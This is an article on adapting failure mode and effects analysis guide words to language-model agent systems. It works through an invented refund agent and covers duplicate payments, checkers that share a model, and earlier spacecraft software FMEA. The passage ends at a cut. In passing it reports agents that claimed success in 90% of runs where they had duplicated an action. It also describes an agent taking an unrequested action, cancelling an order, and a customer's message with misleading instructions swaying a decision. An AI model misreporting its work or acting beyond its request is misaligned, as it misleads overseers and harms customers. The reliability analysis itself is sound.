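# Finding the failure modes of language model agent systems with guide words

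## Failure modes, guide words and the parts of an agent system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method of going through a design part by part, asking how each part could fail and what that failure would do to the rest of the system. Engineers prefer to do it early, while changes are still cheap. The US military published its first FMEA procedure, for hardware, in 1949, and NASA contractors, car makers and hospitals later adopted the method. The military version, called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), adds a second step that ranks the failures by severity and likelihood.

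People asked "how could this fail?" tend to name failures they have already met. Guide words partly correct for this. A guide word is a fixed prompt, such as "premature", "late", "stuck" or "degraded", that the analyst applies to every part of a system in turn, including the parts that look safe. In the 1960s, chemical engineers built their own method around guide words, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Neither method was designed for language models, but both need only a system that divides into parts with stated jobs, and a program built around a language model roughly fits that description.

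### The parts of an agent system

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent system surrounds one or more models with ordinary software so that the text can lead to actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message. Five kinds of part recur in these systems. Failure analysis mainly requires knowing what each part should deliver, because a failure is a departure from that.

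- A *model call* sends a prompt to the language model and should return a text that follows the instructions and agrees with the material in the prompt.
- A *tool call* runs a function outside the model, such as a database query or a payment, and should perform exactly the requested operation, once, and return its result.
- *Memory* holds information between steps or between sessions and should give back what went into it, unaltered and still current, to the task that needs it.
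- The *orchestrator* is the program that selects which model call, tool or agent runs next, and it should start each one when its inputs are ready and end the run when the work is complete.
- A *checker* (a test, a fixed rule, a second model call or a person) examines an output and should pass good work and stop bad work.

The boundaries between these parts are a little artificial. In some systems the orchestrator is a fixed script, while in others a model call makes the selection, so one component belongs under two headings. Several parts may also be calls to the same model with different instructions. A weakness in that model can make them all fail together, even though they look independent on a diagram. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

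### Mode, cause and effect

The vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-1629A, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). In that standard, a *failure mode* is "the manner by which a failure is observed". A *failure cause* is the defect or process that is the basic reason for the failure, and a *failure effect* is the failure mode's consequence for an item's operation, function or status.

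Suppose that in January a traveller asks an assistant to buy a rail ticket for 3 April. A model call writes the date as 04/03, but the timetable tool reads the day first and returns a well-formed list of trains for 4 March. A second model call picks one, and a payment tool buys the ticket. The failure mode of the timetable call is that it returns trains for the wrong date. The cause is a mismatch of date formats, and the effect is a ticket that the traveller cannot use.

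Distinguishing failure modes from their causes is useful because they call for different repairs. The same failure mode could also arise from an old timetable in a temporary store or from a time-zone error. Fixing the date format removes only one cause, while comparing the returned date with the requested date catches the failure mode whatever the cause. Because a failure mode can have more than one cause, MIL-STD-1629A requires the analyst to describe all the probable independent causes of each.

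People often confuse failure modes with their causes and effects. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes novices who consider a maintenance step in which someone could fit a one-way valve backwards and write down "improper maintenance", which is the cause. For a gasket of the wrong specification, they write "leak", which is the consequence. The matching mistakes for the rail assistant would be "bad prompt" and "angry customer". The official definition also blurs the distinction, because the Department of Defense added that a failure mode generally describes the failure's impact on equipment operation, which is an effect. It is better for analysts to limit the failure mode to what someone could observe at the part's output.

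A failure mode has effects at three levels. The *local effect* is on the item under analysis, the *next-higher effect* is on the assembly that contains it, and the *end effect* is on the system as a whole. For the timetable call, the local effect is a result list full of 4 March trains, which is almost the same as the failure mode itself (the standard allows for this). The next-higher effect is that the booking step pays for a train on the wrong day. The end effect is that the traveller is at the station on 3 April without a valid ticket.

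The labels depend on which part of the system the analyst is examining. If the whole booking step is treated as one item, "buys a ticket for the wrong date" is the failure mode and the tool's wrong list is its cause. The ambiguous date, which is a cause when the analyst examines the tool, is a failure mode of the model call. So it makes little sense to ask whether something is a failure mode without saying of which part, and much of the disagreement between lists of agent failures probably arises because the part isn't specified.

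### How an FMEA proceeds

The analyst first defines the system by stating what it should do in each phase of its work, what each item contributes, and what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense wanted failure defined by performance parameters and allowable limits for each output. Such limits are easy to set for a voltage, but somebody has to decide what they are for a paragraph of model output. An analyst who skips that decision will have nothing to measure "degraded" against.

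The analyst next draws two block diagrams. A functional diagram shows what flows from where to where, and a reliability diagram shows which functions depend on which others. The analyst then lists the ways each output could fail and traces each failure upward through the levels. For every failure mode, the analyst assigns a severity, records how an operator would notice the failure and what would compensate for it, and proposes a correction. The final report has to include the problems that no design change could remove.

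All of this goes into a worksheet with one line per failure mode. Turned on its side, with the rail assistant's wrong-date failure as the example, a line looks like this:

| Worksheet column | Entry for the rail assistant |
|---|---|
| Identification number | 2.1 |
| Item or function | Timetable tool call |
| Function | Return the trains for the requested route and date |
| Failure modes and causes | Returns trains for another date; causes: date formats differ, old timetable in store |
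| Mission phase or operational mode | Search, before payment |
| Failure effects | Local: wrong list. Next higher: wrong train bought. End: traveller has no valid ticket |
| Failure detection method | None; the result is well formed and raises no error |
| Compensating provisions | None in the design; the traveller may notice the date on the confirmation |
| Severity classification | III, under a loss statement written for this system |
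| Remarks | Compare returned date with requested date before payment |

In the detection column, the analyst distinguishes between normal, abnormal and incorrect indications. An indication is incorrect when the indicator itself has failed. A checker that passes bad work gives an incorrect indication, so it needs its own lines on the worksheet. The compensating provisions column covers both design features, such as redundant items, alarms and backup modes, and operator actions. For operator actions, the analyst should also consider what happens if the operator reacts wrongly.

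A failure's severity category reflects its worst potential consequence. Category I (catastrophic) failures may cause death or the loss of the weapon system. Category II (critical) failures may cause severe injury or major damage that ends the mission. Category III (marginal) failures may cause minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission. Category IV (minor) failures cause no injury or damage but lead to unscheduled repair. A useless rail ticket doesn't fit any of these categories well. For such cases, the Department of Defense let analysts write similar loss statements based on the loss of a system's inputs or outputs, subject to the customer's approval. The criticality step of a FMECA then combines severity with the probability of occurrence.

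As a ground rule, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, which keeps the work finite. But if nobody could detect the failure, the analyst must also ask what a second failure would do, in case the two together prove critical or catastrophic. Undetectable failures are presumably a minority in a machine, but many failures in an agent system produce fluent, well-formed output and raise no error, as with the wrong-date list. Because these *silent failures* are so common, the analyst of an agent system must routinely consider second failures.

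The analyst can choose what goes on the worksheet in two ways. The hardware approach lists physical items and their failure modes, normally from the smallest parts upward. The functional approach lists the outputs each item should produce and the ways those outputs could fail, normally from the whole system downward. It suits cases where the analyst cannot identify the individual items or where the system is too complex to start from them. The standard permits a mixture. The functional approach is close to the only option for a language model because, unlike the servers, databases and network links around it, a model has no list of internal parts with known failure modes. A rule for replaceable modules helps with larger systems. The analyst examines the module as though it were a complete system, and the failures at its outputs become its failure modes in the larger analysis. The same rule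 can apply to an agent that another agent uses as a tool.

In the foreword, the Department of Defense wrote that the greatest criticism of FMECA was probably its limited use in improving designs. It attributed this to analyses done too late or in isolation from the designers.

### The seven conditions

The procedure so far only organises the analyst's ideas. The ideas themselves come from a list of typical failure conditions in one paragraph of the standard's Task 101. The left-hand column below keeps the standard's wording, except that the last entry is shortened.

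| Condition in MIL-STD-1629A | Everyday word | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Premature operation | Premature | The part starts before the conditions for starting hold |
| Failure to operate at a prescribed time | Late, or never | The part has not acted when it should have |
| Intermittent operation | Intermittent | The part works on some occasions and fails on others, under apparently the same conditions |
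| Failure to cease operation at a prescribed time | Stuck | The part carries on when it should have stopped |
| Loss of output or failure during operation | Lost | The part starts properly, then breaks down or goes silent |
| Degraded output or operational capability | Degraded | Output continues, below the required quality or completeness |
| Other unique failure conditions, as applicable | (none) | Whatever the system's own characteristics, requirements or constraints suggest |

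The guide word "Late" describes only part of the condition "failure to operate at the prescribed time", which also covers never operating at all. If the orchestrator waits thirty seconds for the timetable tool, a tool that answers after forty seconds and a tool that never answers both meet this condition, and nobody could tell them apart at second thirty. But the late answer may still arrive and become attached to some other step, so it is worth giving each failure its own line on the worksheet.

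"Stuck" means failing to stop, as when an orchestrator repeats a search whose answer it already has. People also call a display stuck when it no longer changes, but that is a different failure, *frozen output*, in which the part behind the display may have stopped. "Premature" applies only to starting. The list has no entry for an *early stop*, in which an agent finishes before the work is done. The closest entry is "loss of output or failure during operation", but that suggests a breakdown, and an agent that stops early may report success.

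The Department of Defense required analysts to examine every failure mode and output function against these conditions "as a minimum", and it left the last one open. Nobody claimed that the list was complete, and no counterexample can refute it, because any failure fits under "other". A fairer test is which failures the six named conditions bring to an analyst's mind, and what kind of failure keeps ending up in the seventh. The rail assistant already gives some reason to doubt the named conditions. Its timetable tool started when it should, answered promptly, finished, and returned a full list, but the list was wrong. "Degraded output" can be stretched to cover this, but the phrase makes people think of something poor or partial, and software analysts later preferred a scheme that lists value failures (wrong content, on time) alongside omission and commission.

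The standard explicitly excludes software from its scope, so applying the seven conditions to an agent goes beyond its intended use. It is also no longer in force. The catalogue entry in Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980) gives a withdrawal date of 4 August 1998 and lists no superseding document. Five years before the withdrawal, the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) reported that the vast majority of FMEAs and FMECAs generally followed the military standard, and this practice continued after the withdrawal.

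A replacement arrived only in January 2026, when SAE International published *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), numbered SAE 1025, which applies to "any product, process, or software". In *ASQ RRD series webinar*, a webinar announcement for a society of quality engineers, Gaens (2026) quotes text from the standard saying that SAE intends it to replace MIL-STD-1629A, which is "still a key reference" in aerospace and defence. Gaens adds that the new standard inherited some of the old one's flaws, but doesn't say which. The new standard's scope is wider, but a scope statement is no evidence that the old conditions work on software.

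### HAZOP

HAZOP instead builds its prompts by combining guide words with parameters of the design. It grew out of work at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, where in 1963 three people spent three days a week for four months studying the design of a new phenol plant. They at first asked for alternatives to the design and later for deviations from it. In HAZOP, a team divides the plant into nodes, such as a length of pipe or a vessel, and states what the designers intend for each node in terms of parameters like flow, temperature and composition. The team then combines each parameter with a guide word to name a deviation. For example, "no" with flow gives no flow, and "as well as" with composition gives contamination. Primatech lists seven basic words. "No" means that none of the intention happens; "more" and "less" are changes of quantity; "as well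 as" means the whole intention plus something extra; "part of" means only some of the intention; "reverse" means its logical opposite; and "other than" means that something quite different happens instead. The team skips pairs that have no meaning, such as "no temperature". Primatech holds that these words can generate any conceivable deviation, given the right parameter. Even if that is true, the results depend on the choice of parameters, and Primatech says that teams often pick these from a checklist and probably miss scenarios as a result. In the timetable tool, a team would find the wrong-date failure by applying "other than" to the parameter "date", but could miss it after trying all seven words if it had listed only response time and number of results as parameters.

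## A refund agent examined against the seven conditions

Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods uses an agent to handle refund requests. All figures in this example are invented. A fixed script acts as the orchestrator and runs five parts in order.

- The *reading call* is a model call that takes in the customer's message and records the order number, the items and the reason for the request.
- The *retriever*, a program that searches stored documents, fetches the shop's refund policy and the agent's memory of the customer. The memory consists of notes from earlier conversations, including the bank account in which the customer wants to receive refunds.
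- The *decision call* is a second model call, which chooses between paying, refusing and referring the case to staff.
- The *payment tool* sends the money by bank transfer and returns a receipt.
- The *checking call* is a third model call. It compares the message, the policy, the notes, the decision and the receipt, then passes the case or flags it for staff.

All three model calls use the same language model with different instructions. The policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if the goods arrived damaged.

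### What each part should do

*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for applications on AWS* (Ruiz, 2026) gives software teams a procedure for doing FMEA on cloud programs. The shop also has to set a standard of correctness for the text that its decision call produces. It settles on a rough standard, which is that trained staff would reach the same decision from the same documents.

| Part | Required output | Timing (invented) | Stopping rule |
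|---|---|---|---|
| Reading call | Order number, all items and the reason, as the customer gave them | Starts when the message is complete; answers within 20 seconds | Stops after one record per message |
| Retriever | The policy in force and this customer's current notes | Starts when the order number is available; answers within 5 seconds | Stops when it has returned both, or reported one missing |
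| Decision call | Pay, refuse or refer, with an amount and an account, as staff would decide | Starts when the policy and notes have arrived; answers within 30 seconds | Stops after one decision |
| Payment tool | One transfer of the decided amount to the customer's account, and a receipt | Starts after a decision to pay and, above £200, after staff approval; answers within 10 seconds | Stops after one transfer and one receipt |
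| Checking call | Pass or flag, with a reason | Starts when there is a receipt or a refusal; answers within 30 seconds | Stops after one verdict |

Analysts can apply "premature" and "late" to the timing column, and "stuck" to the stopping rules. An analyst who has trouble filling in a cell of this table has already learned something about the design.

### The 63 prompts

Applying the seven conditions to each of the five parts gives 35 prompts. The Department of Defense also asks for the failure modes of interfaces. A chain of five parts has four interfaces, which add 28 prompts and make 63 in all. In general, a chain of *n* parts gives 7(2*n* − 1) prompts, so each new part adds 14. If every part could exchange messages with every other, as agents do in some systems, five parts would have ten interfaces, for a total of 105 prompts.

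The table gives one failure mode for each part and condition. Most cells could hold several.

| Condition | Reading call | Retriever | Decision call | Payment tool | Checking call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature | Records the request before the customer has finished writing | Searches before the order number is available | Decides before the customer's notes arrive | Pays £300 before staff approve it | Gives a verdict before the receipt arrives |
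| Late, or never | Returns no record within 20 seconds | Returns the notes after 8 seconds | Returns no decision within 30 seconds | Returns no receipt within 10 seconds | Gives its verdict after the case has closed |
| Intermittent | Extracts an order number from a photo on some runs only | Finds the notes on some searches and misses them on others | Approves and refuses the same request on different runs | Rejects a valid transfer, then accepts it unchanged | Flags a wrong amount on one run and passes it on the next |
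| Stuck | Goes on asking for a detail that the customer has given | Goes on fetching documents after finding the policy | Goes on revising a finished decision | Goes on resending a transfer that the bank has refused for good | Goes on sending the same case back for review |
| Lost | Breaks off halfway through a long message | Returns the policy, then fails before the notes | Breaks off before stating the amount | Accepts the request, then crashes | Breaks off before the verdict |
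| Degraded | Leaves out the reason | Returns the policy without its exceptions | Gives a decision without an account | Returns a receipt without the amount | Flags a case without a reason |
| Other | Records a request for a replacement as a request for a refund | Returns the customer's old bank account as the current one | Approves a refund that the policy forbids, with a plausible reason | Pays the right amount into another customer's account | Passes a refund that the policy forbids |

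Some cells describe the same event from two sides. If the notes arrive after eight seconds and the decision call has already started, the retriever was late and the decision call was premature. Both entries can stay because the repairs differ. The shop could speed up the search or make the orchestrator wait. The orchestrator determines when the decision call starts, so the analyst should enter it in the cause column for the premature call.

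The interface prompts catch faults in the handover between two parts that each work properly. An order number could lose its leading zero on the way to the retriever. The orchestrator could attach one customer's notes to another customer's request, pass an amount in pounds to a payment tool that expects pence, or give the checking call the receipt from the previous case. All four faults involve wrong content or a wrong destination, and none of the six named conditions leads to them directly. The conditions are better at finding timing faults. For example, applying "late" to the handover between the payment tool and the checking call suggests a receipt that arrives after the case has closed.

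### Three lines of the worksheet

Here are three completed worksheet lines, again turned on their side. They omit the severity column because ranking is a separate step.

| Worksheet column | Payment tool (4.2) | Decision call (3.7) | Memory, through the retriever (2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Returns no receipt within 10 seconds | Approves a refund that the policy forbids, with a plausible reason | Returns the customer's old bank account as the current one |
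| Causes | Request lost on the way out; receipt lost or slow on the way back; transfer still in progress | Model applies the 90-day rule to undamaged goods; policy wording is ambiguous; customer's message contains misleading instructions | New account saved as an extra note, with the old note left in place; search ranks the old note first |
| Local effect | No receipt for a transfer that may or may not have happened | An approval for a request that should fail | Notes that look complete and contain an old account |
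| Next-higher effect | The refund step repeats the transfer or gives up | The payment tool correctly carries out a wrong decision | The decision names the old account, and the payment tool uses it |
| End effect | Customer receives two refunds, or none | Shop loses the money | Customer doesn't receive the refund |
| Detection | The time limit reveals the missing receipt; nothing reveals whether the money moved | Checking call, if it flags the case | None; the note is well formed and the receipt is valid |
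| Compensation | None yet; the orchestrator repeats the request | Staff can ask for the money back after a flag | None in the design; the bank may return the money if the account is closed |

The memory line and the payment tool's entry under "other" both end with money in the wrong account, but fixing one failure would not prevent the other. In the memory line, the payment tool carries out the decision correctly, while in the "other" entry the tool itself mixes up two account numbers.

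The decision line shows a weakness in the order of the parts, because the checking call runs after the payment. Staff who see a flag can only ask the customer for the money back. A check before the payment could stop a forbidden refund, but it could not catch a wrong amount on the receipt, so the shop would still want a plain program to compare the receipt with the decision afterwards.

### A receipt that arrives late

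Timeouts on the payment line can lead to wrong refunds, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 refund requests time out, which is 50, and in 40 of those the bank had already made the transfer and only the receipt was missing. If the orchestrator repeats every request that timed out without checking whether the bank has paid, it pays 40 customers twice and the other 10 once, as intended. If it never repeats a request, the 40 have the right amount and the other 10 have nothing.

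On these numbers, giving up harms fewer customers than retrying. Its failures are probably also easier to find, since a customer who gets no refund will write again, while one who gets two may stay silent. The shop needs *exactly-once* execution, in which each request takes effect once despite faults. A blind retry provides *at-least-once* execution at best, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a repeated payment of this kind to illustrate the difference.

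Checking the bank's record before repeating a request prevents duplicate payments only for transfers that the record already shows. If 8 of the 40 transfers have not yet appeared when the orchestrator checks, it repeats those requests and pays those 8 customers twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can completely remove the problem for payments and other actions where a repeat has a further effect. The proof compares two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the request was lost and will never take effect. In the other, it is still in progress and will take effect in an hour. Until then, the record shows no refund in either situation. A recovery rule that gets the refund paid when the request was lost must repeat the request at some point, say after ten minutes. Because the evidence is the same in both situations, the rule will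 also repeat the slow request after ten minutes, and the customer will be refunded twice. Waiting more than an hour would solve this case, but not one in which the transfer takes two hours. The orchestrator can rely on waiting and checking only if the bank promises a maximum delay.

The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Li also proves that repeating the request under the same key until an answer arrives is enough to make it take effect exactly once. The key prevents duplicates, and the repeats ensure that at least one copy gets through. In the invented case, the 40 customers would receive no second transfer and the 10 would receive their first.

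The idempotency key goes into the compensation column, but it needs lines of its own because it can fail too. *Idempotent requests*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, explains that keys may be removed once they are at least 24 hours old, after which reusing a key creates a new request. If the orchestrator sets aside a timed-out transfer on Friday and repeats it on Monday, the old key may not prevent a second refund. *API idempotency*, from the payment company Adyen, promises that keys last at least seven days, but Adyen doesn't check for duplicate keys across regions. Stripe also stores the first result even when it is a server error and returns that error to every repeat, so a key could prevent a double refund but leave the customer with no refund at all.

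Another safeguard depends on how the shop sends refunds. By default, Adyen doesn't let the refunds on a payment exceed the amount originally taken, so a second full refund to the customer's card would fail. Repeating a refund also has no further effect in Li's simulated billing service. The invented agent could pay a refund twice because it sends a separate bank transfer instead of reversing the original payment. Adyen's limit also wouldn't stop a repeated partial refund when the total stays under the original payment, as with two refunds of £10 on a £50 order.

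The orchestrator should attach the key itself, because *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that one model's reuse of a valid key depended heavily on how the prompt described an additional key. The model's own account of the case is also a poor way to detect duplicates, because agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

### One failure at a time

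When tracing the late receipt, the analyst assumed that the decision was right, the account was current and the checking call worked. This follows the standard's single-failure rule, which saves a lot of work here. One failure for each of the 63 prompts makes 63 lines, and analysing every pair of those failures would add 1,953 more.

Two of the Department of Defense's exceptions matter a great deal for the refund agent. One covers undetectable failures, and it applies to the memory line because nothing signals that the bank account is old. A second failure could make this one worse. For example, if the confirmation email leaves out the account number, the customer cannot spot the mistake either.

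The other exception concerns safety and back-up items, which in this system means the checking call. Under the ground rule alone, the decision being checked is assumed to be right, so a checking call that passes every case does no harm and the analyst would write "none" under end effect. Under the standard, analysts therefore include the conditions that created the need for the safety item. For the checking call, that condition is a wrong decision. The worksheet line then describes a forbidden refund that gets through both calls, and the analyst must mark its end effect as the result of a double failure.

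Both exceptions apply to combinations that could be catastrophic or critical, and a single wrong refund of £30 is neither. But the agent might repeat the same mistake in every similar case. The shop therefore writes its own loss statement, which counts wrong refunds totalling more than £5,000 in 10,000 cases as critical. Without such a statement, the analyst could follow the rule correctly and never examine the pair.

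### When the checker shares the model

The pair of a wrong decision and a failed check has a simple probability:

P(wrong and passed) = P(wrong decision) × P(check misses it, given that the decision is wrong)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the decision call is wrong in 5% of cases and the checking call misses 10% of wrong decisions, whatever their cause. Then 0.5% of cases, or 50 in 10,000, are wrong and get through. If the checking call instead misses 60% of wrong decisions, because it uses the same model and tends to make the same mistakes, the share rises to 3%, or 300 in 10,000. If each is a wrong payment of £30, the loss rises from £1,500 to £9,000, which exceeds the shop's £5,000 threshold.

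The shop could easily confuse the 10% and the 60%. If staff test the checking call on wrong decisions that they wrote themselves, they may measure a 10% miss rate, but the formula needs the miss rate on errors that the decision call actually makes. The daily figures would not reveal the mistake. If the checking call never flags a correct decision, it passes 95.5% of cases when it misses 10% of the errors and 98% when it misses 60%, so the worse system looks better because it produces fewer flags.

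This is a common-cause failure because a rule the model misreads will affect both calls. The standard defines a *single failure point* as an item whose failure would bring down the system and for which no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates. The checking call provides much less protection against errors that come from the model itself than the block diagram suggests.

The 60% is invented, but measurements suggest it is plausible. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. Three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time on one test set, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on a share *p* of items and their errors have correlation *ρ*, each errs on a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the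 items the other gets wrong. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that share is about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. These judges worked in parallel, though, and a checker that sees a decision and looks for faults in it could do better, or the decision could sway it.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested a case closer to the refund agent, in which models checked their own answers. The six models were small, and the questions were about medical images, which were harder for these models to check than general ones. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own as when it came from another model. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the question again helped little, because the model made the same or a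 compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

Asking a narrower question about one visible detail that would settle the matter helped somewhat. In a trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also withdrew 12.1% of the correct acceptances. For the refund agent, this would mean asking for the delivery date and the evidence of damage instead of asking whether the decision is correct.

It is less clear whether the shop should buy its checking model from another company. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. More recently, Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation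 of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between strong models from the same company. The correlation was only 0.07 between a strong model and a weaker open one, but the weaker models were right only about two thirds of the time. A different supplier is worth trying, but the shop shouldn't assume that the two models' errors will be independent.

A plain program is a better independent check where the rule allows it. It can count the days since delivery or compare the amount with the price paid, and it will not misread the policy the way the model does. But it cannot judge whether a photograph shows damage from the post or from a year of use. Lu and colleagues found that model checkers also help less when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. For such cases, the shop probably needs staff to review a sample.

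Changing the checker's model does not fix the failure in the memory line. The decision call and the checking call both receive the old bank account, so even two unrelated models would agree on it. The common cause is the shared input, and the remedy is to give the checker a separate source, such as the account the customer confirmed most recently.

To keep such dependencies visible, the analyst can list the shared model as a sixth item on the worksheet and check it against the seven conditions. "Late" then covers a supplier outage that stops all three calls at once, and "degraded" covers a new version of the model that reads tables less reliably. The analyst should do the same for the shared policy document and the shared notes.

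### Five failures that were hard to place

While filling in the worksheet, the analyst came across five failures that did not belong clearly under any of the named conditions.

| Failure | Example from the refund agent | Nearest named condition | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | Customer asks for refunds on a kettle and a toaster; the agent refunds the kettle and closes the case | Loss of output, or degraded output | Nothing broke down, and the record says that the case is complete |
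| Unrequested action | The agent pays the refund and also cancels the customer's next order | Premature operation | There was no later time at which the cancellation would have been right |
| Plausible wrong answer | The decision call applies the 90-day rule to an undamaged kettle | Degraded output | The decision is prompt, complete and well written |
| Repeated action | The payment tool sends the same refund twice | Failure to cease operation | Each transfer started and ended properly |
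| Right action, wrong account | The payment tool sends the correct amount to another customer | Degraded output | The transfer is complete and the receipt is valid |

The early stop and the repeated action each fit a named condition if the analyst looks at the refund step as a whole. A step that should pay once but pays twice has failed to cease operation, even though the tool inside it executed each call correctly. An early stop can count as degraded output, because half of the required result is missing.

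If the named conditions keep their ordinary meaning, the unrequested action, the plausible wrong answer and the wrong account fit only under "other". Broadening "degraded" to cover the wrong answer and the wrong account would make it cover almost every other failure in the table too.

The main problem with leaving failures to "other" is that it does not suggest any specific failure, so it helps only an analyst who has already thought of one. Nine of the 63 prompts are "other", and an analyst who writes "none identified" for all nine could complete the worksheet without recording a forbidden refund, a cancelled order or a payment to a stranger. This example cannot show how often that would happen, because the same person invented the agent and its failures.

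Recording failures as "other" also makes it harder for the shop to plan repairs later. A forbidden refund needs a check against the policy, a payment to the wrong customer needs a comparison of account numbers, and an unrequested cancellation needs a limit on which tools the agent can use. If all three are counted as "other", the shop cannot tell from the counts which repair is most urgent.

The shop could remedy this by adding "wrong content", "wrong target" and "not requested" as its own named prompts, which the seventh condition allows, and keeping "other" for anything they don't cover. Applying these three to the five parts and four interfaces would raise the count from 63 to 90.

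## Spacecraft and embedded software: how the guide words changed for programs

Software safety engineers in the 1990s would have recognized the prompts that the shop added to its worksheet ("wrong content", "wrong target" and "not requested"). They also started from the hardware procedure and ended up replacing most of its list.

Donald Reifer, an American software engineer, proposed applying FMEA to programs even earlier, in a 1979 paper for a reliability journal. He wanted analysts to look for hazards in a program's requirements before anyone wrote the code, so that designers could build in defences such as routines that check their own results. Analysts still needed to know what kinds of failure to look for, and experience with hardware was little help.

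### Failure without wear

A valve fails because a seal hardens or a spring breaks, and an engineer who has examined a thousand old valves has a good idea of how the next one will fail. A program has no parts that age, and every copy runs the same instructions every time. In its handbook page on software FMEA, NASA describes software as "either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)". The mistake behind a failure is usually there from the start and stays hidden until a certain input or order of events exposes it.

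A 3.3-volt regulator can fail short and deliver 5 volts, fail open and deliver none, or perhaps settle at some other voltage, but a bug in code "could do almost anything", according to NC State University's course *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems* (2025). The US Federal Aviation Administration advises builders of reusable launch vehicles to take software failure modes from general classes, because the operating experience behind lists of hardware failure modes often doesn't exist for software. The ECSS standard for European space projects allows only the functional approach for software, in which the analyst works from outputs.

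A software failure mode is then a way the output can differ from what the program should deliver, even if the program keeps running. In guidance for contracts, the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) lists failures that happen while software is running, such as performing a function the wrong way, at the wrong time or in the wrong state.

Analysts of software can easily slip from failure modes back to causes. The FAA's example classification sorts nearly 70 faults into six classes, and the FAA warns that the list is incomplete. Many of these faults are programming mistakes, such as a misplaced parenthesis or a wrong sign, which the FAA's own sample worksheet puts in the cause column. For a function that reads propulsion sensors, the worksheet's failure mode column has only two entries: the function fails to work or finishes incompletely, and the function works incorrectly. A useful set of guide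 words has to be somewhere between these two lists in size, because two entries suggest very little to an analyst and 70 are too many to try on every part.

### Two lists for spacecraft software

Robyn Lutz worked on this problem at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and flies robotic spacecraft. She had earlier examined 387 software errors from the testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. Most came from discrepancies between the documented requirements and the working system, so the requirements were an obvious place to look.

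In *Experience Report*, Lutz and Woodhouse (1996) applied software FMEA to the requirements of critical spacecraft software. A longer account the next year covered two projects. The analyses used one list of prompts for data and another for events. The table gives the wording from *Bi-Directional Safety Analysis for Product-Line, Multi-Agent Systems* (Dehlinger and Lutz, 2006), with examples from the invented refund agent.

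| List | Prompt | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Incorrect value | The notes contain an old bank account |
| Data | Absent value | The record has no order number |
| Data | Wrong timing | The notes arrive after the decision |
| Data | Duplicated value | The same refund request arrives twice |
| Events | Halt or abnormal termination | The payment tool crashes during a transfer |
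| Events | Omission | The checking call never runs |
| Events | Incorrect logic or event | The agent cancels an order when it should only pay a refund |
| Events | Timing or order | The payment goes out before staff approve it |

Splitting data from events makes the analyst examine each step twice, once for what it passes on and once for what it does. "Incorrect value" is also a separate prompt for wrong content, which the seven conditions lack. NASA's handbook has a similar pair of tables and sorts events by whether they were expected and whether they were correct, so "unexpected but correct" would presumably cover a properly executed cancellation that nobody asked for.

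Lutz and Woodhouse reported that the method exposed ambiguous, inconsistent and missing requirements. Together with a backward search, it identified four significant issues that the projects had not resolved, involving unanticipated dependencies and complex interfaces between systems. But this is an experience report by the people who did the analysis, so it cannot establish how many problems remained or whether careful reviewers without the lists would have found the same four. NASA calls software FMEA time-consuming and tedious, says that the results depend on the analyst's knowledge, and mentions the "questionable benefit" of an incomplete list of failure modes.

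### Searching from both ends

FMEA is a forward search, in which analysts start with a failure and work out what would follow. In a backward search, they start with an accident and work out what could have caused it, usually with a fault tree. This diagram has the accident at the top and combinations of possible causes branching out below it.

Dehlinger and Lutz demonstrated the combination on TechSat21, a planned group of cooperating satellites whose sponsors cancelled it in 2003. Each satellite was an agent in the older sense of a semi-autonomous program, with no language model. One role, the planner, assigned satellites to new positions to even out their fuel use. The analysts applied the event prompts to the event "move to new position". If a satellite halts partway or never moves, it isn't where the others expect it to be, and they may collide. The analysts rated both failures as major.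 Moving at some later, unknown time may also cause a collision, but they gave this failure the more severe rating of critical, presumably because a satellite that stays where it was is easier to avoid than one that moves unexpectedly.

Each search then serves as a check on the other. Every serious effect on the worksheet should be at the top of a fault tree, and every basic cause in a fault tree should appear on the worksheet as a failure mode. For the satellite's move, all the effects rated major or critical were collisions, so the matching tree has "satellite collision" at the top.

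The same check would help the refund agent. Its worksheet already lists "customer receives two refunds" as an end effect of a lost receipt. Working backward from two refunds, an analyst might also think of an employee who refunds a complaining customer by hand while the agent is issuing the same refund automatically. The worksheet doesn't cover this case because the employee was not one of the five parts. The check won't reveal a failure that both searches miss, which is more likely when one person does both.

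Dehlinger and Lutz also kept an equivalent of "other", an open step at the end of their procedure in which the analyst adds any failure mode not covered by the prompts.

### SHARD

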